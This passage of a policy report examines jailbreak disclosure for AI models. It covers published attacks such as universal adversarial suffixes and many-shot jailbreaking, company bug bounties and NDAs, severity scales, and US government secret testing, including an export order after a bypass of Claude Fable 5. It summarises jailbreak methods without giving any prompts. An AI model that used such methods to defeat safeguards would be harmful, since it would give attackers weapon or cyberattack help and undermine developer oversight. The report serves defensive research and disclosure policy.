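| Harm from one jailbreak | GAO checked that four plans were workable, but did not estimate how often criminals would carry them out | Mostly a guess |

The effort figures still give some indication of r. Many people could afford $58, so attackers probably often find jailbreaks for the weakest models, and keeping a single jailbreak secret is of little use. A jailbreak that takes an expert many hours or a costly automated search to find is more likely to stay private while the developer works on a fix. Keeping a working method secret is therefore most useful for the best-defended models.

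Not knowing the repair time matters more than not knowing the discovery rate. Suppose attackers find a particular jailbreak four times a year on average. If the developer takes a week to fix it, attackers will have it for an average of about six hours before the fix. If the repair takes three months, the average is about 34 days, more than a hundred times as long. Tripling the discovery rate to 12 a year only raises the six hours to about 18, and the 34 days to about 62.

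Developers know when they received each jailbreak report and when they fixed the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organization to publish the frequency, severity and time to fix of jailbreaks for each model. These figures would replace the most important guess in the calculation without revealing how any jailbreak works.

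## Published jailbreak research: what openness has produced

Academic cryptologists can point to ciphers that public attacks eliminated before anyone relied on them. Jailbreak researchers have had only a few years to build a similar record. Their record is also harder to interpret because AI companies were testing their models privately over the same period.

### Two early disclosures

In July 2023 Andy Zou, Zifan Wang and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used an automated search to find attacks on open-weight models, and found that these often worked on closed models too. The attacks succeeded about 66 percent of the time on Google's PaLM 2 but only about 2 percent of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. The researchers told the affected companies before publishing, then released their code. They argued that any dedicated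 team could have discovered the same attack.

In April 2024, after briefing other developers, Anthropic published *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, which describes an attack that relies on very long prompts. The company thought others would probably discover such a simple attack soon, and it wanted more researchers to work on a fix. It also thought the models of the time could not yet cause truly catastrophic harm. That reason is much weaker for today's models.

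Defenses followed quickly. In October 2023 a team at the University of Pennsylvania published SmoothLLM, which cut the success rate of the 2023 attack to below 1 percent on several models. Anthropic reported that, in one case, screening and altering prompts before they reached the model cut the success rate of its own attack from 61 percent to 2 percent. Results like these tend to overstate a defense's strength, because later attackers can adapt to it.

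Companies also relied on work that outsiders couldn't see. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how companies added classifiers, paid outsiders for reports and let government institutes test models before release. By January 2026, testers had spent more than 1,700 hours on an Anthropic defense without finding a universal jailbreak, although they still found narrower ones. Published attacks gave defenders a common set of problems to work on, but nobody can say how much of the improvement came from them rather than from private testing.

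The next month UK AISI published its automated method for attacking well-defended models. CNAS thinks this began an era of easier jailbreak discovery, and notes that the institute broke OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April. The six-hour result is weak evidence of a change, because the institute had already broken some leading models in less time. It also doesn't show that people who only read the paper could work as fast.

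Published jailbreak methods still work on some frontier models. In the tests behind *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, they broke two of the four models cheaply but failed against the other two. An attacker facing the best-defended models therefore probably needs more than a published method.

### What researchers release

Researchers have no agreed rule about how much to publish. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, surveyed 50 papers and found that some released their code, some placed it under embargo, and some included a disclosure statement. Alotaibi and Ahmed take no position on which practice is right but would like a more uniform norm. Their sample isn't typical of jailbreak research, because most of the papers concern diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, and 18 are about fooling image classifiers.

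Collections of test prompts have a similar problem. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviews thirteen collections of requests for malicious code. None documents a takedown policy, a contact for removing content or a timeline for disclosure, although several contain working malware or attack templates that succeed more than 60 percent of the time. Computer security has had longer to develop such practices. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) found that 257 of 1,154 papers mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities. Many of the other papers may have had no vulnerability to disclose, so this figure isn't a compliance rate.

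Four examples show the range of current practice. JailbreakBench, an academic set of tests, requires people to release the attacks they submit. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) used one AI model to attack three others over conversations of up to 10 rounds. The industry consortium MLCommons publishes a benchmark, and 0DIN sells information about AI weaknesses to subscribers.

| Example | What anyone can see | What the publisher holds back | What an outsider can repeat |
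|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Prompts, attacks and scoring setup | Little | The whole test |
| Owiredu-Ashley | Code, attacker model, logs and scores | Attack prompts and two of the five harmful goals | The procedure, but not the exact attacks |
| *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* | Overall scores, scoring rules and error rates | Attack texts, code and records of answers | The general design, but not the scores |
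| 0DIN | A short summary and scores for each model | Full prompts and variants, which customers can buy | Nothing |

JailbreakBench is the easiest to check, but it is also the easiest for developers to train their models to pass, and attackers have the same access to it as researchers.

Owiredu-Ashley ran 15 conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and four ended in a jailbreak. The paper names the general strategies that worked, which earlier research had already described. It leaves out the exact wording but offers the full material to researchers who ask. Owiredu-Ashley gave the companies no advance notice, reasoning that the weaknesses weren't new. Under this arrangement, one independent researcher decides whom to trust. Withholding the prompts may also protect less than it appears to, because the release includes the attacker model, which can write new ones. Even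 someone with the original prompts might get different results, since the study tested each model on each goal only once.

MLCommons has become more open about scores while keeping its attacks private. In October 2025 it published anonymous results for 39 text models, and a year later it named the eight models it tested. Between those releases, MLCommons (2026) wrote that informal collections of attacks made results hard to reproduce and called for attack code that others could validate and rerun. In version 1.0, only authorized auditors and trusted researchers can do so, and one member organization has reviewed the code so far.

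This secrecy matters most because the benchmark's automatic judge is unreliable. Outsiders don't have the answers, so they can't score them again with a better judge. MLCommons also withholds each model's results for particular kinds of harm until it can give margins of error. It reasons that it can't take back a published result, so it judges each release by the worst harm that could realistically follow. That rule is sensible for attack texts, but the worst likely result of publishing a score is often that people misread it, and a clear warning could reduce that risk.

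0DIN's summaries are the hardest for outsiders to check. A summary can name the general tactic, which gives a skilled attacker a clue but doesn't give a researcher who can't pay enough detail to test the claim. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, from June 2026, reports that the company had 11 jailbreaks when one bypass of Claude Fable 5 became news. If so, publication revealed only a small part of what some people already knew. But 0DIN sells access to its catalog, so it has an interest in making the catalog sound valuable.

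Authors who describe a method in detail but withhold the code may also be protecting less than they expect. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system that turns published jailbreak papers into programs that researchers can run under the same conditions, which makes results from separate papers easier to compare. The paper acknowledges that the system may also make misuse easier. Machines may soon be able to rebuild an attack from the level of detail that a good reviewer requires.

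Some evaluators are trying to set disclosure rules in advance. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to publish a disclosure policy. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* promises developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks, but puts most problems with a model's behavior in a separate category. To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must be clearly undesirable, give malicious people meaningful help in the near term, and have a feasible technical fix. Read literally, the last condition would exclude a universal jailbreak that nobody knows how to fix, which may be the kind that most needs careful handling.

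### The dispute over the value of jailbreak papers

Some of the sharpest criticism of jailbreak papers comes from people who work on jailbreaks. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Javier Rando argues that the field has turned into a contest for slightly higher success rates. He compares it to ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which researchers competed for years. A typical paper, he says, makes a small change to a known attack, tries it on a model with a known weakness and reports an improvement of 5 percent. He thinks this teaches readers almost nothing about why safeguards fail.

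As evidence, he notes that researchers still test defenses against the original 2023 attack rather than the many later versions with marginally better scores. They would presumably have switched if the later versions had revealed something important.

Rando thinks major conferences should accept a jailbreak paper if it breaks a defense whose makers claim it is robust, or if it finds a new kind of weakness in a new kind of system. He would not accept a paper for presenting another fictional scenario that works on a model already known to be vulnerable to them. He also sees little value in showing that a small change gets an attack past a patch, because researchers already know that such patches leave the underlying weakness in place.

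Rando reports several objections from his colleagues. They argued that researchers are poor judges of their own work's importance, that writing minor papers can train people who later make larger discoveries, and that systems may be getting safer in practice. Rando partly agrees, but credits most of the safety progress to closed systems with many components. He warns that because these systems are closed, it is harder to tell whether anyone has solved the scientific problem.

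A better reason to repeat known attacks is that claims about defenses go out of date. NIST (2026), presenting a paper by its researcher Apostol Vassilev, argues that a developer can't patch a language model once and expect it to stay safe, but has to keep searching for weaknesses to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. Under this approach, even an unoriginal test is useful if it shows that an old attack works again after a model update. Owiredu-Ashley's experiment has some value because it found that familiar strategies still worked on three recent models, though 15 conversations are far too few to rank the models.

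But much published research doesn't do this kind of checking. Alotaibi and Ahmed found four defenses based on diffusion models, three for systems that classify text and one for chatbots that also accept images. Nobody had published an attack designed to get around any of them, although researchers had published one for a similar image defense. None of the four papers that used diffusion models to attack text systems tested its attack against modern input filters. Across the survey, 13 papers used GPT-4 as a target, compared with five that used Claude and four that used Gemini. The survey covers a small part of the field, but its findings fit Rando's complaint that researchers too often choose easy targets.

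The argument for repeated testing is stronger than the argument for more jailbreak papers. A standing test that applies the same attacks to every new model can show whether defenses still hold, and the attack texts can stay private. Separate papers use different models, requests and definitions of success, so a reader often can't tell whether an attack has improved or the test was easier. A new paper adds more when it explains why a whole class of safeguards fails, and that explanation sometimes requires examples. *Blind Compliance* (2026), which compares jailbreaks to coercive control in abusive relationships, reproduces a jailbreak that its creator had already published, on the grounds that the paper couldn't make its argument without the text.

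### Whether malicious users rely on published research

The main argument against open publication is that criminals will use the published methods. The evidence that these methods could help them is fairly good. UK AISI and FAR.AI both broke models with public techniques, although experts did the work in both cases.

The other claim is that criminals get their methods from research papers rather than from forums or their own attempts. No study seems to have traced this. *Blind Compliance* defends its own publication on the grounds that jailbreaks are already "freely available and widely distributed among jailbreaking communities," but it doesn't measure where malicious users get them.

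For *"Do Anything Now"* (2024), Xinyue Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 131 communities that shared them. One of the most effective prompts had been online for more than 240 days. The collection begins seven months before Zou and colleagues published their paper, so forum users didn't need that research to get started. But many people share jailbreaks out of curiosity or to get around rules they find annoying, and a prompt's popularity on a forum is weak evidence of what a terrorist or a professional fraudster uses.

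Ideas also move in both directions between academic research and the wider community. MLCommons takes its attacks from academic papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and *Jailbreak Foundry* shows how a paper can become a tool for people who would never read it. A criminal who copies a prompt from a forum may be using an academic idea without knowing it, so asking criminals where they found a method could understate the influence of research, even if they answered honestly.

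Reports of misuse don't settle the question either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the terrorist group Boko Haram as an example of malicious actors who already abuse frontier models. But blaming published research for a case like this would require knowing that the group used a jailbreak and where the jailbreak came from.

Developers may have the data to measure how often attackers use published jailbreaks. They could compare prompts from accounts they suspend for serious misuse with published attack texts, and check whether similar prompts become more common in the weeks after a paper appears. Researchers have tracked attacks on software in a similar way after patches came out. A developer could publish the totals without revealing any prompts. The comparison would miss undetected attackers and those who rewrite a published method beyond recognition, so it would give only a minimum count.

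## Current practice: jailbreaks reported to companies in confidence

A researcher who finds a working jailbreak and doesn't want to publish it can try to report it privately to the company that runs the model. Software companies have accepted private reports of security flaws for decades. AI companies do too, but their programs mostly cover flaws in websites, accounts and code rather than jailbreaks. What happens to a jailbreak report therefore depends on the company and the kind of harm the jailbreak allows.

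### Permission to test

A researcher looking for a jailbreak has to ask a model for things its developer forbids. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that this breaks the developer's usage policies, even if the researcher means to report the result. The developer may suspend the researcher's account, and the researcher can't be sure that it won't sue.

Software companies offer a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's general bug bounty includes one. Testers must not destroy or keep data, exploit a flaw further than they need to prove it exists, or demand payment as a condition of reporting it. Anthropic alone decides whether someone has acted in good faith.

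It is unclear whether Anthropic's promise covers jailbreaks. The policy puts them out of scope but also asks people to email them to the company with enough detail to reproduce them. A cautious lawyer would probably tell a researcher not to rely on the promise.

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarizes a proposal by 34 specialists in machine learning, law, security and policy. The proposal includes legal wording that developers could adopt to protect good-faith testers. Longpre and Appel argue that without such protection and a good way to distribute findings, many researchers either don't report flaws or tell only one of the companies affected. More than a year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that legal protections for testers, known as safe harbors, still may not clearly apply to jailbreaks.

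Companies have some reason to hesitate, because a person who wanted weapon instructions could claim to be a tester. A company could limit its promise to people who report promptly and don't share the harmful output. The promise would still bind only that company, so someone testing the same jailbreak on models from five companies would need a promise from each.

### Where each company accepts reports

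According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only Anthropic and OpenAI offer concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Both pay for universal jailbreaks on weapons topics, through programs that researchers must apply to join. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes an early version of the company's program, run with HackerOne, which manages bug bounties. Participants got early access to an updated safety classifier on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and could earn up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

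OpenAI's program covers only biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) opened for applications in April. It offered $25,000 to the first participant to find one prompt that, in a fresh conversation, got the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biosafety questions without triggering moderation. In July OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent, raised the reward to $50,000, and announced that only GPT-5.6 would be in scope after July 27.

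The April terms offered the full reward only to the first person to succeed. That is normal for bug bounties, but it gives people little reason to send in a jailbreak they suspect someone else has already reported. Duplicate reports would help show how often separate people find the same jailbreak, which nobody has measured. A company could pay a small amount for duplicates and publish the count.

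In March, OpenAI also launched a public program for reporting safety problems (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts, for example, attacks in which hostile text takes over a user's AI agent, if they work at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps." OpenAI's examples of unwanted reports are trivial, such as getting the model to use rude language or repeat what a search engine would find, and it makes sense to exclude those. But requiring remediation steps could also exclude serious jailbreaks that nobody knows how to fix. Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability has the same problem.

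Anthropic created its most open channel in the summer of 2026, after the US government's export order on Claude Fable 5. Anyone can report a cybersecurity jailbreak of that model without signing an NDA, though Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with the company, and may tell other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure, rather than the severity of the risk, made this channel so much more open than the weapons program. The timing supports their view. There is also a better reason for some of the difference, which is that people can patch a software flaw a model finds but not a chemical weapon. That justifies stricter rules on disclosing harmful output, and perhaps methods, but not on disclosing that a jailbreak existed.

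A researcher outside the weapons bounties can email such a jailbreak to Anthropic, which gives one address in its general bounty policy and another in its *Voluntary commitments*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go a little too far when they write that the researcher has nowhere to report it safely. But an email address is a weak substitute for a program. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports to its general bounty within three business days, but doesn't make clear whether this applies to emailed jailbreaks.

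Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *FLARE-AI* that Google's program for AI flaws defines four kinds of prompt attack and accepts reports of three. It sends reports of forbidden content to other channels. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the two channels in Google's product. One was a thumbs-down button that offered labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" but gave no acknowledgment. The other was a form for reporting illegal content, which warned that Google might take no action. Neither had room to explain how a jailbreak worked.

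Google argues that a disclosure program is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. That is a reason not to promise a quick repair, but it is a poor argument against taking reports, because a company that needs a long time to fix a problem has more reason to hear about it early.

Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the maker of Grok, also exclude jailbreaks from their programs. SpaceXAI takes reports about its models by email. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent it a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The company may have acted without telling him, but he had no way to know, so he couldn't judge when it would be safe to say anything in public.

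| Company and channel | Jailbreaks it accepts | NDA | Rules on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons bounty | Universal jailbreaks, from accepted applicants | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyber program | Cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, from anyone | No | After agreeing the timing |
| OpenAI, biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks, from accepted applicants | Yes | The NDA covers all findings |
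| OpenAI, public safety bounty | Rare exceptions only | Not for jailbreaks specifically | No separate rule for jailbreaks |
| Google | None through its bounty; feedback buttons and a legal form | No | None for these channels |
| Meta | None through its bounty | No program to join | None |
| SpaceXAI | None through its bounty; an email address | No program to join | None |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may make companies reluctant to take reports. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer's written record of a risk could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. As a sign that companies worry about liability, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit it, but later withdrew its support. This shows a motive for ignoring reports, but not that any company ignored one for that reason. Reports could also go unanswered because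 a safety team is understaffed.

Published grades of the companies' safety practices don't reflect these differences well. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment, while Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. The category covers much more than reporting, so Google DeepMind could match the other two without accepting jailbreak reports.

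### What the reporter signs

Anthropic's program for reporting weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones," outside the program without the company's express consent. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, the model's answers, findings and communications with the company. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave read these terms, a participant may have to keep a weakness secret forever, even after it is fixed, and can't tell a government about one that hasn't been fixed. They also doubt that the terms clearly allow a participant to warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

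There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Someone who posts a working jailbreak on social media gives criminals a chance to use it before the developer can block it. Anthropic has warned that researchers without a legitimate, well-paid way to report jailbreaks might sell them on a black market. A private program lets a company check who its testers are, pay them and show them a safeguard before releasing it.

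None of these reasons requires keeping everything secret forever. Once Anthropic has fixed a jailbreak, saying that it existed, how serious it was and how long the fix took would help an attacker very little. Anthropic expects more openness from others. When it finds a flaw in someone else's software, it sets a deadline after which it may publish, but researchers who find a weakness in Claude through the weapons bounty get no such deadline.

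Anthropic's general bounty is less restrictive. The company supports researchers' right to publish and promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws in other companies' services, but it asks them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw to anyone else until it confirms in writing that they may. The policy sets no time limit of its own for that confirmation, although it refers researchers to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines.

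Strict terms may drive away the people the companies most want to hear from. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them." When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty, commenters on the forum Hacker News objected that participants would have to keep quiet even if OpenAI rejected their submissions. One wrote that the work was in their area but an NDA was a lot to ask. These few comments don't show how many skilled testers stay away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say that many people who find jailbreaks post them on X instead, which the NDAs are supposed to prevent.

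The proposed narrower NDA would let researchers give a general account of a jailbreak after it is fixed, and notify governments and other affected companies at any time. This seems to fit the actual danger better. A company would lose some control over its reputation and would have to trust researchers to describe a method without giving it away, which is harder for a simple jailbreak than for a complicated one.

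### Who decides how serious it is

The company that receives a report usually also grades it, often by criteria that outsiders can't see. A finding that one company puts in its top category might barely interest another. Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, tests unreleased models for several developers, so he has better access than most researchers. Even so, he and Barton-Cooper write that companies listen but dispute the severity of findings, set their own schedules for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act.

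Anthropic's draft scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, is an attempt at a common standard. Anthropic began publishing its ideas after the export order. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners were working on it too. The scale has four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools can do the same, or an expert must sort good answers from bad |
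| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | It works on only one software flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | How little work and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into an attack | The attacker needs a lot of both |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

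Anthropic combines them as follows:

1. The grader scores capability gain first. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as informational, or level 0.
2. Otherwise the grader scores the other three axes and adds up all four.
3. The total falls into one of five bands, from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical). Each band is several times more serious than the one below.
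4. The grader may then raise the level but not lower it. Reasons include an especially dangerous output, a way to combine the jailbreak with others, or a weakness that will take a long time to fix.

The zero in Anthropic's Log4Shell example comes from the first step. Once every scanner could find the flaw, a jailbreak that led a model to it gave an attacker nothing new, so the other three axes no longer mattered.

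This is a sensible way to measure what an attacker gains, but the comparison includes other public AI models, so a jailbreak's level can fall when competitors' models can do the same thing, even if nobody has fixed anything. If several companies released equally capable models with equally poor safeguards, each could fairly say that a jailbreak of its own model added nothing, although together they had made attacks much easier. A regulator would need to know about that combined risk, which the scale doesn't measure.

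Discoverability causes a different problem, because secrecy lowers the score. A company that binds a reporter to silence can then cite the lower score, which the public cannot check. The lower score may still be reasonable for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, since a public one is more urgent than a private one. The draft is also ambiguous, because the same jailbreak can qualify for the highest score, as a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public, and for zero, as one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 so easily that one reporter's silence would hardly have made that model safer. A company could avoid the problem by publishing two scores, one for the jailbreak as it stands now and one assuming it leaked.

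Other companies are moving toward a shared scale. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentioned work with industry partners on a common rating system and a team that responds to new findings around the clock. OpenAI also retests jailbreaks from earlier testing rounds to check that its fixes still hold. In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system modeled on CVSS, the usual severity score for software flaws. According to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026), the system also covers a jailbreak's scope and ease of deployment, so it overlaps with Anthropic's draft.

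A common scale makes grades easier to compare, but a company can still grade in its own favor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want an appeals process in which an independent expert regrades disputed reports. A company could overrule the expert only if its leaders signed off, and public statistics would include how often it did so. They also want scales for jailbreaks involving biological and other weapons, where a company may have to pay outside specialists just to check whether the model's answer is accurate.

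### Who else hears about it

A jailbreak often affects more than one company's models, as FAR.AI found with Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers' rules mostly leave it to the finder to tell the other companies. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers technical vulnerabilities, Anthropic asks people to send a separate report to each affected AI company. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that notifying a dozen organizations could take a day or more of filling in forms.

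Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and public databases. Eight coordinated with other organizations, nine allowed public disclosure and only three let people report anonymously. The longest form had 53 fields and the shortest seven. Recipients considered it critical to know whether a reporter had already gone public or was about to, but only two of the 12 forms included a question about this. The researchers found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the same weakness could plausibly affect the competitors' systems.

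To address this, they built FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool that works in four stages:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions, on whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The tool sends people with such material to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.
2. The reporter fills in six required fields, with more available for those who want to give detail.
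3. The tool produces a standard report that computers can read, and suggests who should receive it.
4. The reporter downloads the report and chooses the recipients.

The tool's design drew on advice from 49 experts at 32 organizations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The version released in July 2026 was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organizations. Its developers tested early versions with security researchers, who filed reports on real flaws and pointed out confusing questions. They have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

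FLARE-AI also can't release anyone from a contract, so a participant in OpenAI's biology bounty who used it to alert Anthropic might break the bounty's NDA. FLARE-AI gives reporters a lot of responsibility too, because the possible recipients include public incident databases as well as developers. Someone who sent a working universal jailbreak to a public database by mistake could end up publishing it.

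The Disclosure Coordination Center that Longpre and Appel described in 2025 would do more of this work itself, by sorting reports and passing them to everyone affected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar center that could grade findings, set an embargo and pay rewards from a fund financed by the companies. They present it as a medium-term goal, and FLARE-AI supplies only the part that sends out reports. A center that graded jailbreaks would also need to keep copies of them. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, so their tool keeps no reports by default. The theft of EternalBlue from the NSA suggests that this risk is realistic.

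The Frontier Model Forum announced its information-sharing agreement in March 2025 and in February 2026 published an update on the exchange of threats and vulnerabilities. Meta joined the Forum in 2024, so a jailbreak that a researcher reports to Anthropic could in principle reach Meta, which doesn't take such reports from outsiders. Private exchange avoids handing methods to criminals, but it depends on members acting on what they learn. The experts who privately evaluated TETRA's ciphers left a weakness they could see in place for decades. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. The Forum could show most of this without describing any method, by reporting how many jailbreaks members exchanged and how long each company took to block them.

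## Current practice: the United States government's secret testing

In June 2026, the United States decided to classify what it learns from some of its own tests of frontier models. Companies, by contrast, rely on contracts to keep researchers quiet about jailbreaks. The new federal system gives the NSA the leading role. The main federal testers had previously worked at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small civilian office within NIST.

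### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a process with four parts:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures how capable AI models are in cybersecurity.
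2. They set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model." The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.
3. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners."
4. Developers and officials together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

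The 30-day period ends when the partners get the model, so the government may see it well before the public does. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

The benchmark measures only a model's cybersecurity capabilities. It doesn't test safeguards or list jailbreaks. But officials who get early access to a model can also look for ways past its safeguards, and Anthropic has promised to let them. The government could classify what its own testers find, but it can't classify a jailbreak that an independent researcher discovers.

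The order lets the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate." The next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, took this to mean that the director decides who sees the results, but the Federation of American Scientists took it to mean that the director decides which models are covered. On Budd's reading, an intelligence agency controls what researchers learn about the models it tests, and Dual EC is a reason to worry about that.

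The order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate finding software flaws and releasing patches. The NSA helps set it up. The order leaves open whether the NSA may use a flaw for its own purposes before the vendor fixes it.

Under its last clause, the section does not authorize officials to require a license or approval for releasing a model, but the clause does not limit their other powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to restrict a model that was already on sale.

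### The pause in CAISI's public reports

On June 9, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the story, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. The officials expected CAISI to keep testing models and sharing the results within the government.

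The instruction came as concern grew that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. There was also a dispute over who should do the testing. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The pause may therefore have had as much to do with rivalry between agencies as with security.

The center has published assessments of three Chinese models since the order, according to a NIST list of its publications: GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, from Z.ai, and Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI. The Associated Press therefore went too far when it reported by November that the center had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The list shows no separate report on an American model since the order. However, the evaluations listed from the year before the pause were also of Chinese models,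 made by DeepSeek, so it is hard to say how many reports on American models the public has lost.

Treating the two groups differently is defensible. Anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model and test it, so the government reveals little by publishing its results, while an American company may have shared an unreleased model in confidence. But the government ends up publicizing the weaknesses of foreign competitors and keeping quiet about those of American companies. The published results therefore don't help a business choose between two American models.

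The center has also published guidance and worked with outside companies. In October Scale AI released a chemistry benchmark called DualChem through a partnership with the center, to help agencies judge the risks of AI models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). On November 9 NIST (2026) published a draft that classifies attacks on AI agents and the defenses against them, and asked for comments by December 18. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from November 24, announces a draft on how to measure uplift, the extra help that people get from a model compared with what they could do without it. Comments on that draft are open until February 22, 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI.)

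Neither NIST draft gives test results for a particular American model. Of the four levels of knowledge, the government openly discusses the general causes of weaknesses but withholds how serious they are in the models Americans use most. This serves customers and legislators poorly, because they can act on information about severity but have little use for a classification of attacks.

The center has been short of leaders and money. Chris Fall, its director since April, resigned in July, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The administration later renamed the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally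 to one of its offices. Some critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. If the center's findings on American models stay secret, outsiders will have no way to tell whether anyone has altered them.

### The export order on Claude Fable 5

The government's most forceful action concerned a single report of a bypass.

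| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public. A few partners get Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. |
| June 12 | The government imposes export controls on both models after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. Anthropic suspends both for all users. |
| June 26 | The government lets a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. |
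| June 30 | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5. |
| July 1 | Fable 5 becomes available again worldwide. |

Officials had some reason to be nervous. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered a model of this class too disruptive for any existing safeguards. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before the release. Three days after the release, Amazon's report seemed to show that the new safeguards had failed.

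#### What weaker models could do

The Amazon researchers had used prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the same problems to weaker models and found that several, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could also find the flaws. All eight models that Anthropic named, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

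If these results are right, the export order protected very little, at least for this finding. Kimi K2.7 is a Chinese model, so foreign users whom the order kept from using Fable 5 could have got the same help from a Chinese company. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only into the classifiers' safety margin.

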